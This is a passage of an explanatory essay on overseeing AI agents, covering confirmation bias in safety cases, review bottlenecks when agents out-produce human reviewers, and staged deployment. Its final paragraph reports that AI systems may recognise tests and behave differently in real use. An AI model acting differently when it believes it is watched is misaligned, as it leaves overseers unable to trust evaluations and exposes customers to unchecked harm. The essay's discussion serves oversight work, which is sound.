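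Leveson has criticised safety cases because they invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers search for ways it could be unsafe. An agent could make the bias worse, because it can quickly write a long, well-organised argument for almost any conclusion.

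Listing in advance what would invalidate the claim helps, because it makes evidence against it harder to explain away later. It works better if someone other than the author has the time and authority to look for that evidence, but it doesn't address dangers left off the list.

### When the author is faster than the reviewer

Much of this practice developed when writing software took longer than reviewing it. Suppose agents submit 200 changes a day, four of them faulty, and people can carefully review only 20. A random sample will contain a faulty change about one day in three, and most of the faults will reach users. Reviewing the riskiest changes first is better if whoever ranks them can recognise the risk.

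Krentsel and colleagues suggest measuring productivity over the whole process, including review, and giving agents less autonomy if they do not improve that productivity. In the example, a company that could safely release only 20 changes a day would gain little from the other 180.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in use. This matters most where the agent itself does the work after release, such as answering customers or approving refunds. An agent is most likely to recognise simulations and recordings as tests, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than good behaviour with real customers. The company may therefore learn how the agent behaves only once it can do real damage, which is a strong reason to start with small refunds that a manager can reverse.
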